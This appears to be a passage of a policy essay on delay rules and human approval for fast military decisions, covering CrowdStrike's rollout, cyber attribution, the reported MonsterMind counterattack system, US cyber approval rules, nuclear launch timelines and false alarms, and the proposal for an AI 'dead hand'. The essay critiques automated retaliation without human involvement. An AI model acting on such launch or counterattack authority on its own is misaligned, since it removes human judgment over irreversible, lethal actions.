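CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft's estimate. Withdrawing the file did not repair those machines, so in many cases a technician had to go to the machine and delete the file by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

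Software companies limit this kind of damage with staged rollout. They send an update to a small share of machines and wait to see whether those keep working before sending it to more. CrowdStrike let customers hold back new versions of its software, but it sent the files that recognise attacks to all customers at once to protect them quickly. If it had sent the faulty file to 1% of the affected machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed. The crashes came almost immediately, so a half-hour pause would have been enough to notice them. After the outage, CrowdStrike began to stage these files too.

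Engineers already accept a delay rule in staged rollout, where an update goes to a few machines before the rest. The delay works because the first machines provide new information during the wait. By default, the update goes ahead if those machines stay healthy and stops if they crash. Missile crews have no equivalent, because they can't launch part of an interceptor and observe the result before launching the rest.

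AI has made this practice harder to follow because it finds flaws faster than organisations can safely fix them. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025. Yuval Itzchakov, chief technology officer of a security company, told Reuters that emergency patches go into core systems within hours, "often without the full testing cycle".

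On 17 November 2026, a classified network went down at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications. The agency said this happened during "scheduled routine maintenance". *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed work to patch flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. AI had helped to find those flaws. Clayton said that some systems did "not come back up" after patching.

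The NSA network appeared to be working again by 20 November, according to *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). An outage of that length would have been a success for an attacker. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a report that bank executives and the NSA privately told members of Congress that hurried fixes had overwhelmed their systems.

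Other outages that month are weaker evidence against haste. Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage, and the government found no sign that the outages were linked. Microsoft traced its failure partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun deploying over the summer. A staged rollout would probably have missed the defect, because it caused no obvious trouble for months.

Defenders don't have to rush every patch. Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck counted 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws in 2026, and attackers were known to have used 1,363 of them, or about 1.4%. A rule could let patches for the flaws known to have been used skip some stages and send the rest through all of them. But a patch can itself show attackers where the flaw is. Grantham-Philips and colleagues mention a Google report that hackers use language models to work backwards from security patches to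 the flaws they fix. Once a patch is public, a flaw that nobody was using may become urgent within days.

### Why attribution takes time

Attribution means working out who carried out an attack. A defender can isolate a machine or block its traffic without attribution, but a state that wants to retaliate needs it.

Suppose an attack reaches an American power company from a server in Brazil. The server's records might show that someone controlled it from a machine in Turkey, whose records might point to a third machine. Each machine has a different owner, who may refuse to help or may have deleted the records. Even when investigators find the computer where the attack began, they have to identify the person using it and determine whether that person works for a government. Malicious code offers clues, such as passages that match code from earlier attacks, but criminals and states copy and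 buy each other's tools.

Recognising that an attack has happened can take time. Moore and colleagues estimated that if the Slammer worm had stopped spreading after ten minutes, identifying the attack would probably have taken "hours or days".

Public accusations can come weeks or months after an attack is discovered. In November 2014, Sony Pictures discovered that hackers had broken into its network, and the US government blamed North Korea 25 days later. The US government took seven months to publicly blame North Korea for the WannaCry worm of May 2017. These intervals overstate how long the investigations took, because governments may know who was responsible for weeks before they announce it. Attribution can be almost immediate if a government is already watching the attackers, though a rule cannot assume that it will be. Dutch intelligence reportedly had access to a Russian hacking group's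 network in 2014 and warned the United States while the group was attacking the State Department.

Early suspicions about who is behind a cyber intrusion are sometimes wrong. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into Defense Department computers. Some of the traffic came through the Middle East, and officials suspected Iraq. Investigators eventually traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and a young man in Israel who had advised them.

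Attackers also plant false evidence. Malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained traces that pointed to North Korean hackers. Security researchers found that someone had forged them, and in 2020 the United States charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

Kaminska (2021) argues that the United States has responded to cyberattacks with restraint partly because of the risks of blaming the wrong party, causing unintended damage and escalating the conflict. An automatic counterattack would remove the time officials have to consider these risks.

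### MonsterMind

In August 2014, the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden told Wired magazine about a programme called MonsterMind. According to the passage quoted in *New Snowden Interview in Wired* (Schneier, 2014), the software would search internet traffic for signs of a foreign cyberattack and stop the attack from entering the country. Older programs could already do that, but MonsterMind would also "automatically fire back, with no human involvement".

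Snowden objected that attackers often route their traffic through innocent countries and can fake its origin, as Reason's *New Snowden Profile in Wired Reveals New NSA Secrets Like 'MonsterMind'* reports. *Snowden reveals secret NSA cyberwarfare program* (Weaver, 2014) includes his example of someone in China making an attack appear to come from Russia. According to The Moscow Times (2014), learning about MonsterMind finally led him to leak NSA documents.

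The evidence for MonsterMind is mainly Snowden's account. The NSA has not confirmed the programme, and no leaked document seems to describe it, so outsiders cannot tell whether its retaliation component ever worked. His objection would still apply to any such system. If the counterattack hit a Russian hospital, Russia would see an unprovoked American attack. If Russia also had an automatic system, it would retaliate against the United States, and the American system would treat that as a second Russian attack. The two systems could keep exchanging attacks even though the people who started the conflict were in a third country.

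An attacker who knew about the automatic response could provoke it deliberately. The incentive to do so would be strongest during a crisis, when a misdirected strike might hit a network that also carries nuclear warnings. Blocking traffic automatically is much less risky, because a mistaken block inconveniences people without damaging anything in Russia. A delay rule for a system like MonsterMind should therefore let it block traffic immediately but hold any counterattack until people have decided who is responsible.

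The expected loss from waiting to retaliate is small, because retaliation cannot undo the first attack and investigators keep finding evidence during the wait.

### Who approves US cyber operations

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover cyber capabilities, so approval rules are the main public constraint on an American AI system that could attack another country's networks.

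For military operations, the central document is National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which Trump signed in 2018. Its text is classified. The law firm Wiley, in *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026), describes it as delegating authority to the defence secretary so that US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, could act with more agility. Barack Obama's earlier directive had required the president's approval for operations likely to have significant consequences, and NSPM-13 shortened the chain of approval without abolishing it.

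Congress also passed a law in 2018 that permits the president or defence secretary to authorise proportionate action in foreign networks if Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting a sustained campaign of cyberattacks against the United States. Another law requires the defence secretary to notify congressional committees within 48 hours after a sensitive military cyber operation, which gives Congress oversight without slowing the operation.

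In August 2026, Trump created a programme in which private companies help with operations against foreign criminal groups. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) puts two directors in charge, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security. They must coordinate with each other and give written approval for every operation. They cannot approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force under international law. A company that finds it has exceeded the approved limits, for instance by targeting a system in the United States, must stop and report it.

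This rule requires consent, and its public text has no exception for emergencies. A company that discovers an imminent attack on critical infrastructure must notify the government, but may still use its own lawful defences. A classified annex may contain further provisions.

The programme could still hit a state by mistake. Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) notes that the memorandum presumes a foreign group is outside government control unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. This presumption makes it easier to act against criminals, who often have loose ties to officials, but it also means the United States may attack hackers who work for a foreign intelligence service when the evidence is unclear. A cautious delay rule would reverse the presumption for groups in nuclear-armed states and hold the operation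 until analysts had looked for government ties.

Rules for defending the government's own networks are much less demanding than those for operations against criminals abroad, which need two departments and a written approval. A June 2026 memorandum lets one official, the NSA director, issue emergency directives for national security systems, according to *Trump memo expands NSA role in cyber defence* (2026).

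None of these public rules clearly settles whether officials may approve an automatic response in advance. Officials might, for example, approve a plan under which software disables the source server whenever a certain pattern of attack appears. They would have consented to the plan without seeing the targets. A drafter who wants human judgment about each target has to require approval of each target as well as the plan.

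### Whether the public demands quick retaliation

Leaders might fear that voters would punish them for waiting. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested how Americans view cyberattacks in a survey experiment and published the full results in 2019. According to their article for Good Authority, almost 1,100 people read about an attack on critical US infrastructure. Some read about a cyberattack, others about an airstrike or a nuclear attack. The researchers also varied the damage, so that they could compare different types of attack that had the same consequences.

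When an attack killed thousands of Americans, support for retaliating with airstrikes depended on the method the attacker had used:

| Method of attack | Support for airstrikes in return |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 42% |
| Conventional attack | 55% |
| Nuclear attack | 62% |

People therefore did not want equal retaliation for equal harm, and their reluctance went beyond airstrikes. Marks (2019), in *Hacking back may be less risky than we thought*, reports that in many cases respondents would not endorse even digital retaliation for a cyberattack as damaging as a conventional one. Kreps and Schneider suggest that people may struggle to imagine a cyberattack that kills thousands, or may doubt that anyone can identify the attacker.

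The experiment did not measure how soon respondents wanted retaliation. They were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, and were reacting to a story. Support was already 42%, a large minority, and might be much higher after a real attack, with funerals on television. Still, the results give leaders little reason to think the public would insist on a counterattack before investigators had finished.

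Delaying retaliation also seems to sacrifice little deterrence. A study of cyber conflicts between 2000 and 2016, published by the Cato Institute, found that "attacks do not beget attacks, nor do they deter them". In most of those conflicts, people had time to choose a response, and their restraint may be why so few escalated. The data therefore cannot show that automatic retaliation would be equally safe, although some supporters of faster retaliation take the first half of the quotation as reassurance that it won't lead to escalation.

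### Reaching into a foreign server to stop an attack

The best objection to delaying action abroad is that an attack may still be under way. Suppose malware is switching off electrical substations one after another, on instructions from a server in another country. The instructions travel through a cloud service that half the economy uses, so blocking it would do enormous harm. Disabling the server might be the only way to stop the outages, and a six-hour hold would leave millions of people without power.

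Such cases are possible but probably rare, since defenders have other options. They can disconnect the substations from the internet and run them by hand. They can ask the cloud company to close the attacker's account, which takes minutes if they and the company have practised. Sometimes they can also exploit a weakness in the malware. In May 2017, a British researcher stopped WannaCry from spreading without breaking into anyone's server. He registered a web address that the worm checked before it ran.

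Breaking into a foreign server in seconds is also hard. A defender who doesn't already know a way in has to find one. Flooding the server with traffic instead may knock out other systems on the same network. Fast action is most feasible against servers that a government has already studied, and officials can consider those targets before an attack begins. AI that finds flaws within minutes could weaken this argument.

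In a few remaining cases, people would die if the government waited, and no domestic measure would work in time. Obama's 2012 directive, which Snowden leaked, made an exception for such cases that let the defence secretary act against an imminent threat or an attack in progress without the president's prior approval. The exception applied only if ordinary network defence was insufficient and the action was non-lethal, limited and unlikely to have significant consequences.

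A delay rule could use a similar exception, with tighter conditions for an AI system:

- The attack is in progress and endangers lives or an essential service.
- Isolation and blocking have failed or cannot work in time.
- The system has observed the target server directing the attack within the last few minutes.
- The action only interrupts the server's connection. It deletes nothing and cannot spread to other machines.
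- A duty officer approves the specific server.
- The interruption ends after an hour unless a senior official renews it, and the government tells the host country immediately.

These conditions avoid most of the attribution problem because the defender has to know which machine is sending the commands but not who is behind it. The defender can often identify that machine from network records within seconds, although attackers can forge the return address on one-way traffic such as Slammer's. The rule should therefore require evidence of a two-way connection, in which the server has received replies at its address, because that is much harder to fake.

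The duty officer adds perhaps a minute. If that is too long, the system can still isolate and block on its own. Letting it act abroad without a person would save the minute but would recreate MonsterMind on a smaller scale, and an attacker could exploit it by running an attack from a hospital's server. The officer may be able to find out what else the attacking machine does before cutting it off. If it also runs an intensive care unit, the exception should not apply, and the defender must rely on containment and help from the host country.

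## Nuclear retaliation on warning of an attack

A president who receives a warning of nuclear attack has far less time than an official deciding whether to retaliate for a cyberattack. The missiles' flight time limits the decision to about half an hour, and other people need most of that for work they must do before the president can decide.

### From launch to the last useful order

A missile fired from a Russian silo takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. American satellites detect the heat of its engines almost immediately. Ground stations send the data to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, to US Strategic Command, and to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that warns of air and missile attack. The officer on watch has under two minutes to evaluate and report the alarm, according to Falcone and colleagues.

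According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), US procedure is to seek agreement between two sources that work on different physical principles, such as an infrared satellite and a radar. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* (2025) estimates that ground radars could detect a missile about ten minutes after launch, depending on its launch site.

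Meanwhile, officers hold a series of conference calls, bringing in more senior people as the evidence gets stronger. If the attack looked massive, they would probably call the president at once, before any radar had confirmed it. The White House Military Office would find the president and connect a secure line, and the head of Strategic Command would present the strike options. Once the president had chosen one and given an identifying code, the Pentagon centre would send a coded order to the launch crews. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading critic of the system, said the centre would take about a minute to do its part, and that land-based Minuteman missiles would then fire in two minutes and submarines in 15 (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2024).

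The table below puts these steps in order, using the five-minute minimum launch sequence from Falcone and colleagues. The submarine missile's flight time, the time of radar confirmation, and the five minutes for reaching and briefing the president are assumptions.

| Step | Land-based missile, 30-minute flight | Submarine missile, 12-minute flight |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | Minute 1 | Minute 1 |
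| Warning crew reports | Minute 3 | Minute 3 |
| Radar confirms | Minute 10 | Minute 5 |
| President has heard the options | Minute 15 | Minute 10 |
| Last order, five minutes before impact | Minute 25 | Minute 7 |
| Left for the decision | 10 minutes | None |

A submarine close to the coast would more likely aim at Washington than at silos in Montana or North Dakota. In that case only the order has to get out before impact, which gives the president three or four more minutes to decide, but the president may need that time to escape. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) interviewed 33 officials and experts for *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress requested. They concluded that an attack aimed at the national leadership is the most worrying case for decision time.

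### Why the estimates differ

Published estimates of how long the president would have to decide vary widely. Lewis allows two or three minutes at best in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*. Blair gave roughly six minutes in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* and at most ten in a 2017 Japan Times article. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit, cites a limit of 12 minutes, and the clock in the Nuclear Biscuit simulation started at 15.

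These estimates assume much the same missile flight time but differ mainly in when they count the president's decision time as starting and ending. A president who joins the call at minute 5, before radar confirmation, and counts the briefing as thinking time has 20 minutes until the last order in the table. A president who waits for the radar and then hears the options has ten. If aides need five more minutes to wake the president, and commanders want the order three minutes early for safety, two minutes remain. The Nuclear Threat Initiative puts the launch process at two minutes for land-based missiles and 12 for submarines, so planning to fire both before impact leaves ten fewer minutes for the steps before it than planning to fire only land-based missiles.

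Many of the larger figures are also upper limits. A drafter should plan for the smaller ones, because a rule has to work when the president is asleep or in a motorcade. Two minutes leaves no time for a mandatory wait, and 15 leaves time for one more sensor report but hardly for a discussion. Any longer delay means giving up the option of firing the silo missiles before the warheads land, so the case for it depends on how often warnings are false and what the country would lose by waiting.

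### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed 250 Soviet missiles approaching, then 2,200, because a training tape simulating an attack was running on the live warning system. Officers contacted the satellite and radar sites directly, learned that they had detected nothing, and concluded in about six minutes that the alarm was false. By then, the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off without him, and fighters had also taken off.

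On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip made screens show 200 incoming missiles when there were none. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers called off the alert within minutes because command posts were seeing different numbers and the sensors had detected no missiles. The fault recurred three days later, before engineers had traced it. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that during one of these alarms the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was a minute from telephoning President Carter when he learned it was false. Historians disagree about which alarm it was.

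The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983. A new satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the sensors. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, decided after about five minutes to report a malfunction. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the new system. Petrov later recalled that he could be sure only after 23 minutes, when the missiles would have arrived.

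On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from northern Norway to study the aurora, and a Russian radar crew saw something that resembled a missile from an American submarine. Norway had notified Moscow in advance, but the notice had not reached the crew. Officers activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase and tracked the rocket until they could tell it was heading away from Russia, which by the usual account was about eight minutes after launch. Analysts still dispute how close Russia came to a decision.

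A ten-minute wait would have shown that three of these alarms were false, and a 25-minute wait would have shown that all four were. People resolved them without a delay rule because nobody in authority was determined to fire. A rule would have mattered if a more frightened leader had wanted to act on the first report. In 1995, even a short wait might have seemed too dangerous. Postol (2022) estimates that Russian leaders get only seven or eight minutes of radar warning of a submarine-launched missile, so the officers spent roughly all of that time identifying the rocket.

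Experts disagree about whether the record of false warnings is reassuring. Chambers and colleagues think it is, because staff identified every past false warning before it reached a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons, and they describe safeguards added since. In War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*, Natalie Montoya and Scott Kemp of MIT reply that some faults get past the rule requiring two kinds of sensor. The 1979 tape supplied simulated data for both kinds, so the screens showed a confirmed attack. Staff discovered the error by checking with the sensor sites. A military that routes all its sensor data through one AI system before anyone sees it would lose that check.

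All four alarms also happened in peacetime, when a surprise attack seemed implausible. During a conventional war, officers who half expected a nuclear attack would have less reason to doubt a warning, and with some radars already destroyed, they would have fewer ways to check it.

### How many missiles would survive

Missile silos are the main reason for launching early, because they cannot move and the attacker knows where they are. Submarines at sea are hard to find, and bombers can take off without attacking anyone. The attacker's own missiles add to the urgency. Cold War planners classed enemy missile bases, bomber bases and command centres as "time urgent" targets, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a research institute at George Washington University. Destroying them quickly required missiles that were ready to fire at once.

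Montoya and Kemp tested how much the United States would lose by waiting. They simulated Russian attacks on all 400 American silo missiles, with 10,000 runs for each size of attack. One warhead per silo left about 205 missiles intact. An attack with every ballistic missile Russia had deployed, which put three or four warheads on each silo, left about 102. Montoya and Kemp assumed, in Russia's favour, that none of its missiles would fail and that no explosion would disrupt the warheads arriving behind it. Scientific American's *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (1983) had similarly concluded that fears for the silos were exaggerated.

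Montoya and Kemp then compared the surviving missiles with the targets. They counted 126 Russian silos and 12 bases for mobile missiles, bombers and submarines. With two warheads for each silo and four for each base, destroying them would take 300 of the 400 American missiles and leave 100 for everything else. After an all-out Russian attack, those 300 missiles would have little purpose, because Russia would already have fired the weapons they were meant to destroy. The 102 surviving missiles could do the job of the other 100. This calculation depends on Russia firing everything. If Russia fired only half its missiles, the silos and bases would still be worth hitting.

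In War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*, Adam Lowther and Derek Williams argue that the launch on attack option is meant to deter an attack by making Russia unsure whether its warheads would hit empty silos. If Russia knew that the missiles would stay in their silos, it could fire a first wave with fewer warheads, use satellites to see which silos had survived, and fire again at those. They also expect an attacker to hit submarines in port and bombers on the ground, since American bombers have not been on daily nuclear alert since 1991. Russia could also build a larger arsenal now that New START, the treaty that limited both countries' deployed warheads, has expired.

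The weakness of the two-wave attack is that the United States could fire its surviving missiles before the second wave arrived. The second wave needs another half hour of flight, plus time to assess the damage, and by then nuclear explosions would have removed any doubt that the attack was real. Russia would also have to accept retaliation from the submarines already at sea. Montoya and Kemp count about 1,000 warheads on US submarines, some of which are in port. If an attack destroyed half of these warheads, about 500 would remain, in addition to those in the silos. Lowther and Williams warn that underwater drones and better analysis of satellite data may make submarines easier to find, which is a reason to review the policy regularly. But they agree that submarines are survivable once they reach the deep ocean.

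The US government largely accepts that its forces would survive an attack. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, it said the country "does not rely on a launch-under-attack policy to ensure a credible response". Three former heads of Strategic Command have called for abandoning the option to launch under attack.

All of this assumes that someone could still give the order after the first explosions. An attack that killed the president and cut communications could prevent retaliation even if every submarine survived, and a president who feared this might fire early regardless of how many missiles would survive. In the test for when to wait, the loss from waiting (W) therefore comes less from the possible destruction of the silos than from the possible loss of the chain of command.

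### Decide under attack

James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who commanded NORAD and later became vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, proposed a way to wait without that risk. *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (Winnefeld, 2019) calls it "decide under attack". On receiving a warning, the president could order a response that begins a few hours later. Submarines, bombers that had already taken off, and any surviving silo missiles would carry it out. If the warning proved false, the president would cancel the order. If the attack was real and killed the president, the forces would retaliate anyway.

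Winnefeld asks whether the attack is real and whether the president launches at once. Two of the four possible combinations of answers are disasters. The table's last column adds the outcome under Winnefeld's delayed order.

| | President launches at once | President does not launch | President gives a delayed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack is real | Retaliation, with silo missiles included | Possibly no retaliation at all | Retaliation hours later, even if the president is dead |
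| Warning is false | Nuclear war by mistake | A close call | The president cancels the order |

Having watched many exercises, Winnefeld thinks a president would very probably be unsure in those minutes. A president who sees only the first two columns must then risk one disaster or the other. With the delayed order, the country would lose some silo missiles if the attack were real and go through a few terrifying hours if it were false. If the president survives a real attack, the delay also allows time to adapt the response to what the enemy did.

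Winnefeld concedes that the delayed order could fail in one way. It would start a nuclear war if the warning was false, the president had ordered a response, and then either the whole command system failed in peacetime or the president became incapacitated with no successor at hand. He calls the odds minuscule. If a president gave such an order on a false warning once in 1,000 years, and an unrelated breakdown prevented its cancellation once in 10,000 times, a war would start this way about once in ten million years.

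Those invented odds hold only if the events are independent, and an enemy could cause them together. Falcone and colleagues, who support the proposal, describe an attacker who fakes a convincing warning across several sensor systems, waits for the president's order, and then disrupts communications. They answer that the delay leaves time to find another channel, which is easier when no bombs have fallen. The option might also lead a president to order retaliation on weaker evidence, expecting to be able to cancel it. Each such order carries a small risk that the cancellation fails.

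The danger is that the order takes effect by default when the delay expires. Most delay rules can drop an action that nobody confirms, but this one has to let it proceed, because otherwise killing the president would prevent retaliation. A drafter could reduce the risk by adding a second condition, so that the order takes effect only if nuclear explosions have occurred on American or allied territory. The United States already has satellites that detect nuclear detonations. Half an hour after the reported launch, they could show whether any warheads had exploded, which would settle nearly every false alarm, including a real missile with no live warhead. The remaining hours would be used to confirm the result and reach the submarines. But the condition works only if the sensors survive the attack and crews can learn what the sensors recorded.

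Winnefeld would keep the option of an immediate launch for a president who was certain, whereas Falcone and colleagues would replace it. Keeping the option makes Winnefeld's proposal easier for the military to accept, but it leaves some pressure on the president, since an adviser could still urge a launch before the silo missiles are destroyed.

### Taking missiles off prompt launch

A president can ignore a policy of waiting more easily than a physical change to the missiles, such as removing a part that technicians must reinstall before launch. Under proposals of this kind, usually called de-alerting, restoring readiness typically takes many hours or days.

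In *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear Use by Increasing Leadership Decision Time*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Andreasen proposes that all nuclear-armed states take their weapons off prompt launch within a decade. The United States and Russia would go first, beginning with missiles in silos. Russia relies more heavily on land-based missiles and would object that American submarines could still strike quickly. Andreasen suggests that both countries keep their submarines at or beyond the edge of their missiles' range. This would especially help Russian leaders, who have little warning of a submarine attack. He also proposes that the United States study devices that destroy a missile after launch, which would make a mistaken launch partly reversible.

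The standard objection, made by Chambers and colleagues, is that in a crisis each side would want to make its missiles ready again before the other did. If Russia saw American crews restoring their missiles, it might strike before they finished, and the race would bring nuclear forces into a dispute earlier than necessary. A US nuclear policy review reached the same conclusion in 2010. The European powers raced to mobilise in a similar way in July 1914.

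The incentive to race would depend on what a state could gain by winning. If one side's ready missiles could disarm the other, both would have to hurry. If each side has hundreds of warheads at sea, striking half-ready silos would gain little and invite retaliation. The objection is therefore strongest against taking all weapons, including those on submarines, off prompt launch, and much weaker against a change confined to silos. Even then, a frightened government might not reason this way. Verification is also difficult, because a hidden stock of spare parts could let one side restore its missiles faster than the other expects.

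Chambers and colleagues add that crews taken off daily alert would lose practice and make more mistakes when rushed. They prefer to keep the option to launch promptly and make a president less likely to need it by strengthening communications, protecting forces and rehearsing with senior advisers. They consider preparation the easiest improvement, since most officials who would join the emergency call have had little exposure to the process. Rehearsal would help a president use ten minutes well, but it would not provide more evidence about whether the attack was real.

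### The proposal for an American "dead hand"

In August 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the shortage of time to respond to an attack might require the United States to have a nuclear command system that relied on artificial intelligence. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summarised the idea as giving AI control over the launch button. The proposal is called a "dead hand" after a Soviet system, also known as Perimeter, that reportedly allows retaliation after an attack has killed the leadership. By most accounts, people in a bunker still have to send the final command.

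Lowther thought critics had caricatured the proposal. *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (Lowther, 2019) describes AI as one of four possible remedies for "attack-time compression", his term for new weapons leaving leaders too little time to detect an attack, decide and give orders. He expects the sequence to become decide, detect, direct, in which leaders choose a response in advance and a system carries it out once it detects the attack. He answers the objection that AI makes mistakes by saying that people do too, and that nuclear safety has always depended on layers of checks.

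In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) disputes the premise that new weapons have shortened warning times. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle, which rides a rocket into space and then manoeuvres through the atmosphere, is slower over long distances than an ordinary ballistic missile. Russia's nuclear torpedo could not reach the command centre in Nebraska. Submarine-launched cruise missiles could hit Washington with little warning, but they could also do so during the Cold War.

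In contrast, AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that glide vehicles steer around sensors, get much closer before detection, and cut the time for a decision to less than ten minutes. The two accounts are compatible if they refer to different sensors. Satellites can detect the rocket that launches a glide vehicle as early as any other rocket. Radar will detect the low-flying vehicle much later than a warhead arcing through space, and the vehicle's target stays uncertain until near the end of its flight. Leaders would then have about as long to decide as before, but would spend more of that time relying on satellites alone.

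O'Brien's second argument holds even if warning times are shrinking. Lowther and McGiffin had pointed to AI's success at Go, a board game in which both players can see every piece. In a nuclear crisis, an enemy plants false data, and conventional fighting destroys the sensors and networks that the system depends on. Software that treats a lost data feed as a sign of attack might launch because of a power cut, while software that ignores such losses might miss a real attack. AI has advanced enormously since 2019, but no further improvement can recover information that a destroyed radar never collected.

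O'Brien also lists simpler ways to guarantee retaliation. British prime ministers write sealed letters telling submarine captains what to do if the government is destroyed, and an American president could do the same. The president's aircraft could regain the ability to refuel in flight, which would let it stay up longer. Winnefeld's delayed order is another such option. Like a dead hand, it makes killing the president pointless, but a person decides during the crisis and can still change their mind.

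### Current launch postures

The US military is always ready to launch promptly on warning if the president authorises it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The United States keeps secret how far its war plans depend on doing so. In *On the Precipice*, Hays (2026) says it is unclear whether the plans centre on firing before impact, after the first explosions, or once the whole attack is over. He thinks the ambiguity is deliberate.

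According to the National Security Archive, the Soviet Union adopted a similar posture and Russia has kept it. Russia's published nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, lists reliable information about a ballistic missile launch against the country among the conditions for using nuclear weapons, so it allows nuclear use before any warhead explodes. Postol argues that Russia's warning times are short because it lacks satellites that watch for launches worldwide, but some other analysts rate its newer satellites more highly.

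China traditionally kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles and planned to retaliate after absorbing an attack, but that is changing. Andreasen quotes the head of Strategic Command telling the Senate in 2021 that China was developing the ability to launch on warning, and the Pentagon has since reported progress on early-warning satellites and hundreds of new silos. A third country that launches on warning would add to the danger, because its officers have had less time to learn from false alarms from its newer sensors.

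### Whether AI warning gives leaders more time

The US military wants AI to help with nuclear decisions without making them. In testimony that Hays quotes, General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in 2025 that AI would "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Hays thinks well-designed AI could make warning data clearer and so leave time for longer discussion among more people.

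The timeline suggests that AI would save little time. Satellites already detect a launch almost at once. The officer on watch takes less than two minutes, so software that did the same job instantly would save less than that. AI cannot make a warhead rise above a radar's horizon any sooner. It might shorten the briefing, and the Pentagon has been developing a display to help presidents understand the situation, but the president still has to understand the options. Chambers and colleagues expected that better sensors for missiles in flight would often be expensive and add only a little time.

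AI's larger effect would be on confidence in the warning. If software could reliably tell a missile from sunlight on clouds, a president might receive at minute 3 the confident assessment that now takes until minute 10. But that confidence would come from satellite data alone, without the radar's independent check. It may also be misplaced. Falcone and colleagues point out that developers have almost no real attacks to train on and must rely on simulations, which depend on intelligence about foreign missiles. A system trained mostly on Russian and Chinese missiles might misread a new North Korean one. Because the system would correctly report "no attack" every day for years, its users would come to trust it more than its record on actual launches justified.

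A president who hears "99% confident" may decide faster instead of using any time the software saved to deliberate. A delay rule could guard against this by requiring radar confirmation regardless of the software's confidence level, and by giving the warning officer access to the original sensor data. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for independent safety reviews that also cover AI in intelligence and other supporting systems, where a mistake could shape a leader's view of a crisis before any alarm sounds.

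AI could save far more time by detecting preparations for an attack hours or days before a launch. Chambers and colleagues thought that this kind of warning had more potential than better missile sensors. In O'Brien's example from 1962, American intelligence photographed a Soviet cargo ship, the Aleksandrovsk, loading at a naval base that stored nuclear warheads and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963. If software had matched them in October 1962, Kennedy's advisers could have learned about the warheads while they were still considering an invasion.

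## Requiring Congress to approve nuclear first use

A government considering nuclear first use can choose when to strike, so its leaders can usually deliberate for days without losing the option. American officials spent more than three months discussing targets in Japan before the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945.

The harm from waiting (W in the test for when to wait) is therefore usually close to zero, while the loss from a mistaken attack (F) is enormous. This makes a long delay easier to defend for first use than for any other military decision. But a determined leader can wait until a fixed delay ends and then attack, so most proposals require someone else's consent.

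At a Senate hearing in November 2017, the political scientist Peter Feaver distinguished between the military waking the president and the president waking the military. The military wakes the president when sensors report an attack, and the president has only minutes to respond. A president who wakes the military to demand a strike needs many people to cooperate, and they have time to ask why.

### The president's sole authority

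The president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's agreement. The defence secretary has no veto, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, is an adviser outside the chain of command. The same procedure covers both first use and retaliation. Because it has to allow a response to incoming missiles within minutes, it also allows the president to start a nuclear war that quickly.

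No statute spells out the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike. It grew out of President Truman's order of 10 August 1945, the day after the Nagasaki bombing, that the military drop no more atomic bombs on Japan without his express approval. That order was a restraint on the generals. Once missiles existed, presidents had a different reason to decide alone, because consulting anyone else might take too long, but that reason rarely applies to first use.

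Officers have a duty to refuse illegal orders. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had led Strategic Command, told the 2017 hearing that the military would not carry out an illegal nuclear order. When a senator asked what would happen next, he said he did not know. Officers might also find it hard to recognise an illegal order. Military lawyers review the standard strike options in advance, so an order to carry one out would look lawful to the crew, even if the president had no good reason for giving it.

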